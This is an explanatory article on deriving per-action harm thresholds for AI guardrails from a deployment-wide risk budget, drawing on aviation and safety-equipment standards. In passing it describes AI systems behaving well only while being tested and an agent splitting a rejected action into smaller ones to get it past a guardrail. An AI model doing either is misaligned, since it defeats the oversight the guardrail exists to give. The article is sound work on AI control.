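# Setting per-action harm thresholds for AI guardrails from a deployment-wide risk budget

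## What does a harm-probability guardrail do, and why does its threshold matter?

An AI agent acts without asking a person about each step. It might run commands on a computer, send messages, move money or steer a vehicle. A guardrail checks each action beforehand and can stop it. In some proposed guardrails, a model estimates the probability that the action will cause a particular harm, and the guardrail rejects the action if the estimate is above a fixed threshold, C.

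Researchers have put a lot of work into estimating the probability of harm and much less into choosing the threshold, although the threshold determines how much harm gets through. A threshold of one in a thousand is probably strict for an agent that acts ten times a year, but an agent that acts a million times a day could cause a thousand harms a day, on average, without ever exceeding it. So nobody can judge a threshold by looking at single actions. The alternative is to start from the total risk that the whole deployment is allowed to carry and work back to a threshold for each action.

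### The accept-or-reject rule

Suppose a company uses an agent to manage its servers and wants to avoid permanently losing customer data. It sets the threshold C at 0.001. The agent proposes deleting an old database to free up disk space. A separate model, the estimator, takes the proposed deletion and its context (what the disk holds, what the agent did earlier, when the last backup ran) and estimates the probability of permanent loss at 0.004. This is above 0.001, so the guardrail rejects the deletion. The agent then proposes copying the database to a second machine. The estimate for copying is 0.0002, so the guardrail accepts and the agent makes the copy. If the agent proposes the deletion again, the estimator computes a new probability with the copy included in the context.

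The guardrail accepts an action if the estimated P(harm | action, context) ≤ C and rejects it otherwise, regardless of how useful the action would be.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule in this form. An earlier reinforcement learning technique, probabilistic shielding, does something similar, but it needs a correct model of the environment. The 2024 paper addresses the case where nobody has one. Its theorems bound the true probability of harm using the theories that remain plausible given the data. Harm is a yes-or-no variable, H, with H = 1 if the harm happens. The paper doesn't specify the harm, so whoever writes the description can choose any outcome that fits a yes-or-no format. The variable doesn't measure severity, so a lost spreadsheet and a lost archive count equally if both satisfy the description.

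Even an agent that passes thorough testing before release may be dangerous, so a guardrail checks its actions at run time. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls such tests spot checks. They can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out, because conditions after release differ from those in the tests, attackers think of things the testers did not, and an AI system may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A guardrail has the narrower job of assessing one action at a time, which doesn't require showing that the agent is safe in general.

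Working systems already use this kind of threshold. *CORA* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate mobile phones, executes a proposed action only if the action's risk score is at or below the threshold.

### World model, specification, verifier

The guardrail fits into a wider scheme. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that attach a quantitative safety guarantee to an AI system. They too worry about relying on tests: OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, and users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Their scheme has three components:

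- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it, including how uncertain that description is.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The paper ranks verifiers by the strength of their guarantee, from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure is Level 9. An estimate that becomes correct only in the limit of unlimited computation is Level 6, and a neural network's harm estimate may be no stronger than this even when it is described as a "bound".

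In the server example, the world model yields the 0.004, the specification names permanent loss of customer data as the harm, and the verifier compares the probability with the threshold C. Bengio and colleagues put C in the verifier, which checks whether the risk falls below "some acceptable level". In the original framework, though, the specification is supposed to encode society's risk criteria, ideally set through collective deliberation. Once the specification is reduced to a yes-or-no variable H, it no longer states how much risk is too much, and that limit becomes a bare number inside the verifier.

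A better world model can correct the estimated probability of harm from 0.004 to 0.003, but whether 0.003 is too high depends on what people are willing to accept. The threshold C has to express that judgment as a probability for a single action, such as one deletion. Dalrymple and colleagues instead describe a societal risk curve, which sets how many times a year events of a given size may occur across a whole activity. Somebody has to convert that annual frequency into a probability the verifier can use for each action, and the framework's definition has no step for this.

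Switching an agent off after the guardrail rejects an action can itself be dangerous, as when the agent is controlling a moving car, so the paper calls for a trustworthy backup system that can bring things to a safe state.

### Who proposed such guardrails

In February 2024, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published the first version of its Safeguarded AI programme, which set out a plan for a "gatekeeper" (Dalrymple, 2024). This AI would model the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. The gatekeeper would have to prove something like an upper bound on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences. In one example specification, the bound covers the chance that the other AI injures a person who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Much of the proof would be done before deployment, but the plan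 also allowed for a fast verifier at run time and a backup policy to take over when verification failed.

The paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues followed later in 2024, and Bengio and colleagues published it in 2025 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. By then a larger plan had grown up around the idea. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that researchers would train to explain and predict the world without giving it goals of its own. One of its intended uses is to guard AI agents, in three steps:

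1. The Scientist AI works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, since rules in ordinary language are ambiguous.
2. It estimates the probability that the agent's proposed output violates at least one of those interpretations.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold, it blocks the output.

The plan is to start by adapting existing language models to do this and later train a system from scratch. The plan also requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, since a smarter agent could find ways around it.

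ARIA has meanwhile changed course. In an ARIA interview from November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed anyway, and ARIA stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. In May 2026 the programme had a new director and a new thesis. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". She moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and formal verification, which will be applied first to cybersecurity, with the broader aim of making society more resilient.

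This is a judgement about politics and timing. Nobody at ARIA reported that gatekeepers had failed technically, and the new thesis still lists an upper bound on the probability of harm, relative to doing nothing, among the specifications the tools should be able to express. So the programme will still face the question of how high the bound may be.

### Who chooses the threshold

These proposals mostly leave the choice of threshold to somebody else. Bengio and colleagues try several values of the threshold, C, in simulation and report how each performs, but they don't recommend one or give a method for picking one. In the Scientist AI proposal, they call the threshold "predefined" in one place and "specified" in another, and in their summary they leave the decision to "our risk tolerances". Dalrymple planned to fund two to four teams of social scientists whose tasks would include setting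 acceptable risk thresholds, and Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate over acceptable levels of risk.

This division of labour is sensible up to a point, since machine-learning researchers have no special authority on how much risk the public should bear. But a panel of citizens, a regulator or a company's board is likely to settle on something like "at most a one per cent chance of this happening over the next year", not 0.0000004 per action. Converting one to the other takes arithmetic, statistics and some assumptions about how good the estimator is, and each side can easily assume the other has done it. The most recent work in this line, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), at least sets one threshold for individual queries and another for the risk that remains over the whole deployment. It is a safety case from LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director.

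### Twenty-five actions

The 2024 paper has a footnote that shows how far apart the two can be. It concerns a simulated game of at most 25 moves, in which a harm ends the run. If every move carries a harm probability of 0.1, the chance of getting through one move safely is 0.9, through two moves 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and through all 25 moves 0.9^25, or about 0.07. The chance of harm somewhere in the run is therefore

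1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 0.93.

Bengio and colleagues use this to explain why harm was frequent with the threshold C at 0.1, even under a guardrail that they had given the true probabilities. Every move the guardrail accepted had a harm probability of at most 0.1, but that threshold was too high for a run of that length.

It is a worst case, of course. The calculation puts every move exactly at the limit, and most of what a real agent does (reading a file, say) would presumably fall far below it. So 0.93 is the amount of risk that a threshold of 0.1 permits over 25 actions, and the actual risk may be much smaller. The permitted risk is still the figure that matters to someone who wants a guarantee, and it depends on the number of actions at least as much as on C:

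| Harm probability of every action | At least one harm in 25 actions | At least one harm in 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.63 |

The same arithmetic applies to systems with formal proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that provably meets its specification according to a world model, where the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The specification then holds in the real world over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 0.37.

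### Counting harm over a whole deployment

Comparing a threshold with a total requires defining what the total covers. The harm event is the defined bad outcome, here the permanent loss of customer data. An instance is one running copy of the AI system. The action count, N, is the number of accepted actions across all instances in a stated period. It excludes rejected proposals because the agent never carries them out. If the company runs 40 instances, and each takes 25 accepted actions a day for 30 days, then N = 40 × 25 × 30 = 30,000. The risk budget, B, is the maximum total risk of the harm event allowed for the deployment over the same period.

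"Total risk" can mean two things, however. It can mean the probability of at least one harm event, or it can mean expected harms, the average number of harm events. Take just two actions, each with a harm probability of 0.1. Expected harms are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, whatever the connection between the two actions. The probability of at least one harm does depend on the connection:

- If the actions are independent, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.
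- If the same hidden fault would make both go wrong together, it is 0.1, and when harm comes it comes twice.
- If one action can go wrong only when the other does not, it is 0.2.

When actions are independent and their risks are small, the expected number of harms is close to the probability of at least one. Twenty-five such actions at 0.001 each give 0.025 expected harms and a 0.0247 chance of at least one. At 0.1 each, they give 2.5 expected harms and a 0.93 chance of at least one. (In the simulated game, both measures come to 0.93 because the first harm ends the run.) For the company with 30,000 actions a month, a threshold of 0.001 permits as many as 30 expected losses of customer data, a figure too large to be a probability. If the company meant its budget as a one per cent chance of any loss in a month, the threshold permits expected losses 3,000 times that figure.

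## Where does a deployment's risk budget come from, and in what units?

Suppose the server company's budget is a one per cent chance of permanently losing any customer data in a month. Someone had to choose that figure, and it means little until they also define what counts as a loss and whose data it covers. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and dangerous cargo have set and published such figures for decades, but AI developers have published very few.

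### What a budget has to state

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how other industries limit risk and what a similar limit for AI would have to include. Its "risk threshold" caps the risk from a whole activity, such as releasing a model, so it corresponds to the risk budget B, not the per-action threshold C.

A risk budget needs a harm event with a stated severity. "The agent injures someone" and "the agent kills at least 100 people" need separate figures. The budget also depends on how broadly the event is defined. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, roughly the old total. Splitting the same dangers into six categories and allowing 30 in a million for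 each would have doubled the permitted risk, even if no one had intended to raise it.

There also has to be a rule about causes. Koessler and colleagues start from a test that courts use: would the harm have happened but for the model? Since that test lets in a huge number of remote effects, they suggest that a budget could count only direct ones. Harm to a user would then count, and harm to a worker whom AI has displaced would not. (Whether the budget should cover all the risk or only the risk that the AI adds is a separate choice.)

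The period that a risk budget covers is hard to choose. Aviation limits risk per flight hour and the nuclear industry limits it per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months, which fits the business cycle, but they point out that a terrorist group might take several years to develop a biological weapon, so the harm would fall outside the period. One solution is to count the risk from every action the guardrail accepts during the year, even if the harm comes later. It also matters whether the limit is a rate or a total. A limit per flight hour permits twice as many accidents when flying doubles. Similarly, a limit per action would permit twice as much harm if an AI company's customers doubled their use, whereas an annual total would force the company to tighten the threshold C.

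A limit on individual risk permits more expected deaths when more people are exposed. Many regulators limit each person's risk of death to one in a million per year, which permits 0.01 expected deaths a year among 10,000 people living near a plant, but 100 among the 100 million users of an AI service. So regulators usually add a limit on societal risk, meaning the risk that one event kills a group of people. The US nuclear regulator applies its individual limit to people within one mile of a plant and its societal limit to people within 50 miles. An AI company that sells its services worldwide may have no comparable boundary.

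Finally, whoever sets a budget has to choose which quantity it limits. Suppose one deployment causes an average of one accident a year, each killing one person, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a single disaster that kills 1,000 people. Both have one expected death a year, so a limit on expected deaths treats them as equally acceptable. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one death in a year is about 0.63 for the first deployment and 0.001 for the second, but the first has a negligible chance of killing 1,000 people in a year. A strict limit on the chance of any death would therefore rule out the first, while a strict limit on the chance of 1,000 deaths would rule out the second.

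The expected number of harms is probably the right measure for frequent losses that a company can repair or pay for. The probability of at least one occurrence suits a harm that nobody is willing to accept even once. When the possible harms range from one death to thousands, a single figure isn't enough.

### Societal risk curves

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that once developers have to supply quantitative safety assessments, society could hold them to a societal risk curve, which sets a separate limit for each size of event. Engineers usually draw the curve as an F/N diagram, with the number of deaths, N, along the bottom and the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths, F, up the side. (This N is unrelated to the action count.) The curve slopes downwards because people tolerate large accidents less often than small ones. An activity is acceptable if its own frequencies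 stay below the curve at every size.

How steeply the curve falls is a moral choice. The Dutch nuclear industry's limits are one in 100,000 a year for accidents with 10 deaths, one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths, so an accident ten times as large has to be a hundred times as rare. If only expected deaths mattered, it would have to be just ten times as rare. Starting from the same limit for 10 deaths, that rule would allow accidents with 1,000 deaths a hundred times as often as the Dutch limits do.

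A guardrail's yes-or-no harm variable can represent individual points on a curve, though not the whole curve. A company could define several harm events, such as "at least 10 deaths" and "at least 100 deaths", give each its own budget, and have the guardrail accept an action only if it passes the test for every event.

Regulators disagree widely about where the curve should lie. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of accidents with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million a year (British rules for transporting dangerous substances) to one in 100 billion a year (Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels). Part of that gap may come from what each limit covers, since a limit on one tunnel ought to be stricter than a limit on a whole trade. Even so, the limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so a number borrowed from another industry should not be treated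 as settled.

Most regulators nonetheless seem to have borrowed existing numbers, which is probably why one in a million per person per year is so common. Some have looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. A few have tried to weigh costs and benefits. Shipping regulators calculated airline revenue per death, using revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. That method would work badly for AI if much of its benefit is scientific progress that never produces revenue.

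### How aviation reached one in a billion

Aviation's best-known limit began with the accident record. The current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), includes a history of the figure, which goes back to British regulators and the certification of Concorde in the 1960s:

1. The regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour.
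2. They estimated roughly that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That left 10^-7 per hour for all system failures together.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions (ways for its systems to fail) that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share.

The result is 10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9, or one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition.

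Only the first of the three inputs was close to a measurement. The figure of one tenth was a rough estimate, and the regulators assumed 100 conditions because checking that all the hazards together stayed below 10^-7 was impractical. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be three times what the regulators intended.

The figure is still in force. The FAA now gives limits for four levels of severity, which work like a societal risk curve with four steps:

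| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 or less |

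The guidance describes a catastrophic failure condition as one that nobody expects to happen in the entire life of all aircraft of a given type. A type with 1,000 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours would accumulate 50 million flight hours. Over that time, a single condition at the limit would produce 0.05 expected catastrophes, which fits the description, but a hundred such conditions would produce five. Real aircraft presumably do better, since most conditions will be below the limit.

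The FAA says that its probability values, including the one-in-a-billion figure, are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting them isn't enough. As a rule, the design must also prevent any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Manufacturers also have to support their calculations with engineering judgment, because the calculations are uncertain.

### Failure rates for safety equipment

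IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure rises too far. It sorts safety functions into four "safety integrity levels". Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the permitted failure rates:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use | Probability of failing when needed, for functions needed less than once a year |
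|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A year has 8,760 hours, so a function that just meets level 1 fails dangerously about once in 11 years of constant use, and one that just meets level 4 about once in 11,000 years.

The strictest IEC figure is 10^-9 per hour, the same as in aviation, but the IEC bands cover the failure of a protective device, while the aviation limit covers a failure condition and its effect on the aircraft. When a protective device fails, an accident follows only if something else has gone wrong as well. If a plant needs its shutdown system once a year and the system fails one time in 200, the dangerous event happens once in 200 years on average. A guardrail is also a protective device, so the deployment's harm rate depends on how often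 the agent proposes something harmful as well as on the guardrail's error rate.

The standard doesn't set the acceptable risk either. Engineers compare the plant's risk without protection to a criterion from an authority, a company or society at large, and choose the level that reduces the risk enough to meet it. According to Lundteigen, engineers treat a required failure probability below 0.00001 as unrealistic and redesign the system, and some industries rule out level 4 altogether, although railway signalling relies on it. AI companies have no comparable convention for when the harm probability they ask an estimator to certify is unrealistically small.

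### What AI developers and lawmakers have stated

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these by estimated risk or by other measures, such as what a model can do. Developers have mostly used capability thresholds, which require a company to add safeguards once a model can, for example, give real help with building a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues think companies should keep relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. But they want companies to define risk thresholds as well and use them to decide where to set the capability thresholds. Otherwise, a company may tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without knowing it. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to see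 its risk estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable.

Few companies had taken this advice by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. The other nine scored below 10.

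Several developers describe the harm they want to avoid. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's framework sets the threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither company states an acceptable probability for such an event, so each gives a position on the horizontal axis of the F/N diagram but none on the vertical axis. xAI sets no tolerance for loss of control over an AI system, and Google DeepMind says that its thresholds for misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) are exploratory and include no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. Loss of control and misalignment are among the risks that Bengio and others designed harm-probability guardrails to limit.

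Stelling and colleagues also found no developer with a measurable target for its safeguards, such as the maximum share of attempts to trick the model that may succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve some freedom to judge their safeguards by what competitors do, and a risk budget set that way would loosen whenever a competitor became more careless. The scores cover only what companies have published, so a company could have undisclosed internal figures.

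Legislation has started to build on these frameworks. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give regulators a framework that meets certain criteria. For "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, the Act requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", which leaves whoever judges it to decide the level. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A precise risk budget would presumably be easier to enforce than a vague one, so companies have a reason to avoid precision.

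### Who should choose the number

Developers currently decide how much risk is acceptable, mostly implicitly. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should decide instead, because the public bears much of the harm and companies have an incentive to discount harm to others. Dalrymple and colleagues favour public deliberation, which has a precedent in the consultations the US nuclear regulator held when it set its safety goals. Almost all the AI developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on seeking outside guidance about their risk tolerances.

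The main argument for letting companies set the risk limit is that they know what their systems can do and how customers use them. A regulator with a numerical limit would also need the staff and expertise to check each company's estimates. These are reasons to let companies estimate the risk, but they don't settle who should set the limit. Governments also have information that companies lack, such as intelligence about terrorist groups.

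Some critics go further and argue that a general-purpose technology, like electricity, has countless effects that its makers can neither foresee nor be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues partly agree, and would apply risk thresholds mainly where a single event could do large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the user. A guardrail's budget is easier to defend against this objection because it covers one named harm event and the actions of one deployment.

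When companies don't set the budget themselves, one that wants to deploy can no longer argue that the risk is acceptable, so it has more reason to argue that the risk is low. Koessler and colleagues therefore want regulators to verify the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest giving different assessors different steps of an attack (for a biological weapon, the idea, the acquisition, the production and the release), which makes it harder for anyone to aim for a convenient overall estimate.

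### Are such numbers too precise?

The main objection to numerical budgets is that nobody can estimate the risks well enough to set one. AI has caused few large accidents, so the estimates have to come from models and expert opinion, which are least reliable for rare and extreme events. Nobody can put a probability on a danger that nobody has thought of. A precise figure like 0.0003 may make a guess look more reliable than it is.

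Koessler and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their own proposal. They reply, in part, that a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not it names a number. This seems right for the budget, since people can decide how much risk they will tolerate without knowing how large the risk is. The doubtful precision is in the risk estimate they compare with the budget.

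Aviation engineers can support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion hours, even though confirming it directly with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. They calculate it from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to measure. If one part fails in one hour out of 10,000 and its backup in one out of 100,000, both fail in the same hour with probability 10^-9, provided the failures are independent. The FAA expects manufacturers to look for anything that could break that independence, such as a fire or a maintenance error. AI mostly lacks an equivalent method, because a neural network that estimates harm has no comparable set of parts with known failure records.

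Koessler and colleagues advise against using a risk threshold as the sole basis for a strict rule about whether to go ahead while estimates remain unreliable. A guardrail that accepts every action with an estimated harm probability at or below C applies exactly such a rule. How much this matters depends on the harm event. A company that has run servers for years can check the estimator's probabilities against its records of lost data, but no such records exist for an AI-assisted pandemic. In the pandemic case, an estimate above the threshold should be enough to stop an action, but an action with an estimate below it should still have to meet other requirements, just as an aircraft system that meets the one-in-a-billion figure still has to satisfy the rule on single failures.

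## How does a total budget become a limit on each action?

The simplest way to get a per-action threshold C is to divide the budget B equally among the N actions, so that C = B/N. The server company has a budget of 0.01 a month and 30,000 accepted actions, so each action may have a harm probability of at most 0.01 ÷ 30,000, or about 3.3 × 10^-7. This is 3,000 times stricter than the company's original threshold of 0.001. The guardrail would now reject even copying the database, because its estimated harm probability of 0.0002 is 600 times the new limit.

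The derivation below treats the harm probabilities as correct. Errors in the estimate call for a stricter limit.

### Why dividing the budget works

Number the accepted actions from 1 to N. Let X_t be 1 if action t causes the harm event and 0 if it doesn't. The history of action t is everything that came before it, including the earlier actions, their results and the context in which the agent proposes action t. Suppose that for every action and every possible history,

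P(X_t = 1 | history) ≤ C.

The proof then takes three steps:

1. The harm probability of action t is at most C after every history, so its average over all histories is also at most C. Action t therefore adds at most C to expected harms.
2. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, whether or not the parts are related. So N actions produce at most N × C expected harms.
3. The probability of at least one harm is never larger than expected harms, because every run with a harm adds at least 1 to the count and every other run adds 0. So this probability is also at most N × C, which is the union bound.

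Setting N × C equal to B gives C = B/N. The bound still holds if the agent takes fewer than N actions, because the actions it doesn't take cause no harm.

The proof doesn't require the actions to be independent. As in the earlier example of two actions at 0.1 each, dependence between actions can make harms cluster, but it can't raise the average above N × C.

The proof requires every harm to belong to at least one accepted action. Some actions cause harm only in combination, such as switching off a backup and then deleting a file. When the agent proposes the deletion, the history shows that the backup is off, so the harm probability is high. If the company counts the same loss under both actions, it overstates the total, which is safe. But the rule misses losses from things the agent failed to do, such as never starting the nightly backup, because no accepted action carries that risk.

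### The product rule

If the budget limits the probability of at least one harm, the threshold can be slightly looser. The limit C holds after every history, so it also holds after every history in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Given no harm in the first t − 1 actions, action t passes without harm with probability at least 1 − C. Multiplying over all N actions gives

P(no harm in N actions) ≥ (1 − C)^N,

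so the probability of at least one harm is at most 1 − (1 − C)^N. Setting this equal to B and solving for C gives C = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/N).

The proof of this bound uses only the conditional limits, so the bound also holds for actions that are not independent. Independent actions reach it when they all sit exactly at the limit. The earlier pair of actions that could not both go wrong had a 0.2 chance of at least one harm, which exceeds the bound of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 because the second action breaks its conditional limit. If the first action goes well, which happens with probability 0.9, the second has a harm probability of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, which is above the limit of 0.1. A guardrail that took the first action's good outcome into account would reject the second.

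So the product rule works only if the history includes whether earlier actions caused harm. This restriction matters in practice because a company may not discover a lost archive until someone needs it months later. Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow for data that never record whether harm occurred. With such data, a guardrail could correctly put both actions at 0.1, accept both, and end up with a total of 0.2. The division rule still holds in this case because it needs only the average harm probability of each action.

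The product rule also gains very little when the budget is small. The proportional gain is roughly B/2. With a billion actions, the two rules give:

| Budget B | C = B/N | C from the product rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 × 10^-11 | 1.005 × 10^-11 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.000 × 10^-10 | 1.054 × 10^-10 | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.000 × 10^-10 | 6.931 × 10^-10 | 39% |

Half a per cent is far smaller than any plausible error in a harm estimate. The division rule is the better default, and it also works when the budget is an expected number of harms. Such a budget can be larger than one, where the product rule has no meaning. For example, a company that can tolerate an average of five minor data losses a month can set B = 5.

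### Similar calculations in published systems

*Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses the same addition to control what an agent spends. Its gate predicts an upper limit on the cost of each action and accepts the action only if that limit fits within the remaining budget. If each accepted action has at most a 5 per cent chance of breaking the budget, then 1,000 accepted actions produce at most 50 expected breaches. On real data, a version of the gate that assumed normally distributed errors achieved 92 per cent coverage instead of the intended 95, which would raise that maximum from 50 to 80.

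*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) divides a failure probability equally. It presents a design for a system that monitors a deployed AI and attributes its risk to three components: the datasets, the hardware and the model. Each component has its own risk budget. When a component's estimated risk rises, the system changes the AI's operating conditions, for example by switching to a safer model or disabling code execution. It doesn't accept or reject single actions.

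The operator chooses a total failure probability, the highest acceptable chance that any component exceeds its budget at any of the next T steps. With three components, there are 3T opportunities for this to happen, and each gets an equal share of the total. If the total is 0.01 and T is 1,000, each share is 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or about 3.3 × 10^-6. If the probability of each failure stays within its share, the union bound guarantees that the chance of any failure is at most 0.01, again without assuming independence.

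Banerjee and Raju define risk as the expected magnitude of harm, and a failure as a component's risk exceeding its budget. Their guarantee covers these failures but does not bound the probability of harm. An AI system could stay within all three budgets at every step and still cause harm, because the budgets allow some risk. Turning the guarantee into a limit on harm would require adding the harm that the component budgets permit.

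Their theorem also shows that an equal split becomes harder to satisfy over a longer period. CENTRY has to subtract its calibration error (here, the most by which it may underestimate the probability of a failure) from each share. In the example, the calibration error can't exceed 3.3 × 10^-6, and at that limit the estimated failure probability has to be zero. Doubling the number of steps halves the largest allowable error. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that operators would have to establish the calibration for each deployment, and that an equal split is easy to use but not necessarily efficient.

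### What counts as one action?

The action count N and C both depend on what counts as one action. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a year, each task takes 50 tool calls (requests to another program to do something, such as edit a file), and the yearly budget is 0.01. The limit is then 10^-8 per task or 2 × 10^-10 per tool call.

The company could also count tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that an average agent request uses 48,282 tokens, based on data from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models. If each tool call takes one such request, the company's agents use about 2.4 trillion tokens a year, and the limit is 4 × 10^-15 per token.

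All three limits permit the same total, provided the guardrail checks the same unit that the company counts. They aren't equally practical, though.

A single token usually has no effect on the outside world until it forms part of a complete command or message. Token counts also vary with the kind of work, and a higher count doesn't make the work proportionally more dangerous. On OpenRouter, a coding request consumes 61,007 tokens on average, while a request that involves neither coding nor agent tasks consumes 9,477.

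Tool calls are a more natural unit because the guardrail can stop one before it runs. In *Agents leave receipts. We read 1.46 million of them*, Aghajani, Melvær and Requena count each query, edit or publication for the content-management company Sanity as one call and one action. Calls can still differ widely in size. One might read a single document and another might run a script that deletes 10,000 files, and the estimator has to assess the whole script as one action.

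Whole tasks are closer to how people use agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenAI's agent Codex and treats a delegated workflow, rather than a conversation, as the relevant unit. A growing share of Codex users delegate tasks that would take an experienced person more than a full working day. To approve such a task all at once, a guardrail would need a harm probability for steps the agent hasn't chosen yet, and it would have no later chance to intervene. Besanson had a milder form of this problem with costs. Green SARC is meant to assess entire plans eventually, but so far it assesses only the next step.

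For a guardrail that checks actions as they come, the tool call is probably the best unit to count. The company should also cap the number of calls, N. Otherwise an agent could get a rejected action through by splitting it into ten smaller ones, each just below the threshold. With the cap, the ten parts use ten shares of the budget, and the total stays within B.

### How large N gets

Large AI services don't publish counts of accepted actions, but their usage figures show the likely scale. ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, up from 1 billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. The number is probably much higher now. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had passed a billion active users by July 2026.

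Most prompts only ask for text. Johnston and colleagues found that 21.9 per cent of ChatGPT turns in one week of June 2026 used at least one external tool, compared with 60.3 per cent of Codex turns. Applying the ChatGPT share to the 2025 volume gives about 550 million turns a day that use tools. This is a rough estimate of the number of actions, because one turn can involve many tool calls and some of those are harmless web searches.

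The business software company Salesforce counts "Agentic Work Units", each of which can be a processed prompt, a completed chain of reasoning or a tool call. It counted 7.2 billion of them from August to October 2026, but a guardrail would need to check only some of these. Token counts are far larger. Google's model interfaces for developers process 32 billion tokens a minute, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*.

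With a budget of 0.01 a year for one harm event, these figures give the following limits, if each rate continues for a year:

| What is counted | Number in a year | C = 0.01/N |
|---|---|---|
| The server company's actions | 365,000 | 2.7 × 10^-8 |
| Salesforce's work units | 29 billion | 3.5 × 10^-13 |
| ChatGPT turns that use a tool | 200 billion | 5 × 10^-14 |
| ChatGPT prompts | 910 billion | 1.1 × 10^-14 |
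| Tokens through Google's developer interfaces | 17 quadrillion | 6 × 10^-19 |

Counting tool-using turns instead of prompts raises the limit by a factor of less than five. Either way, the limit is many orders of magnitude below 0.00001, the lowest failure probability that designers of safety equipment consider realistic.

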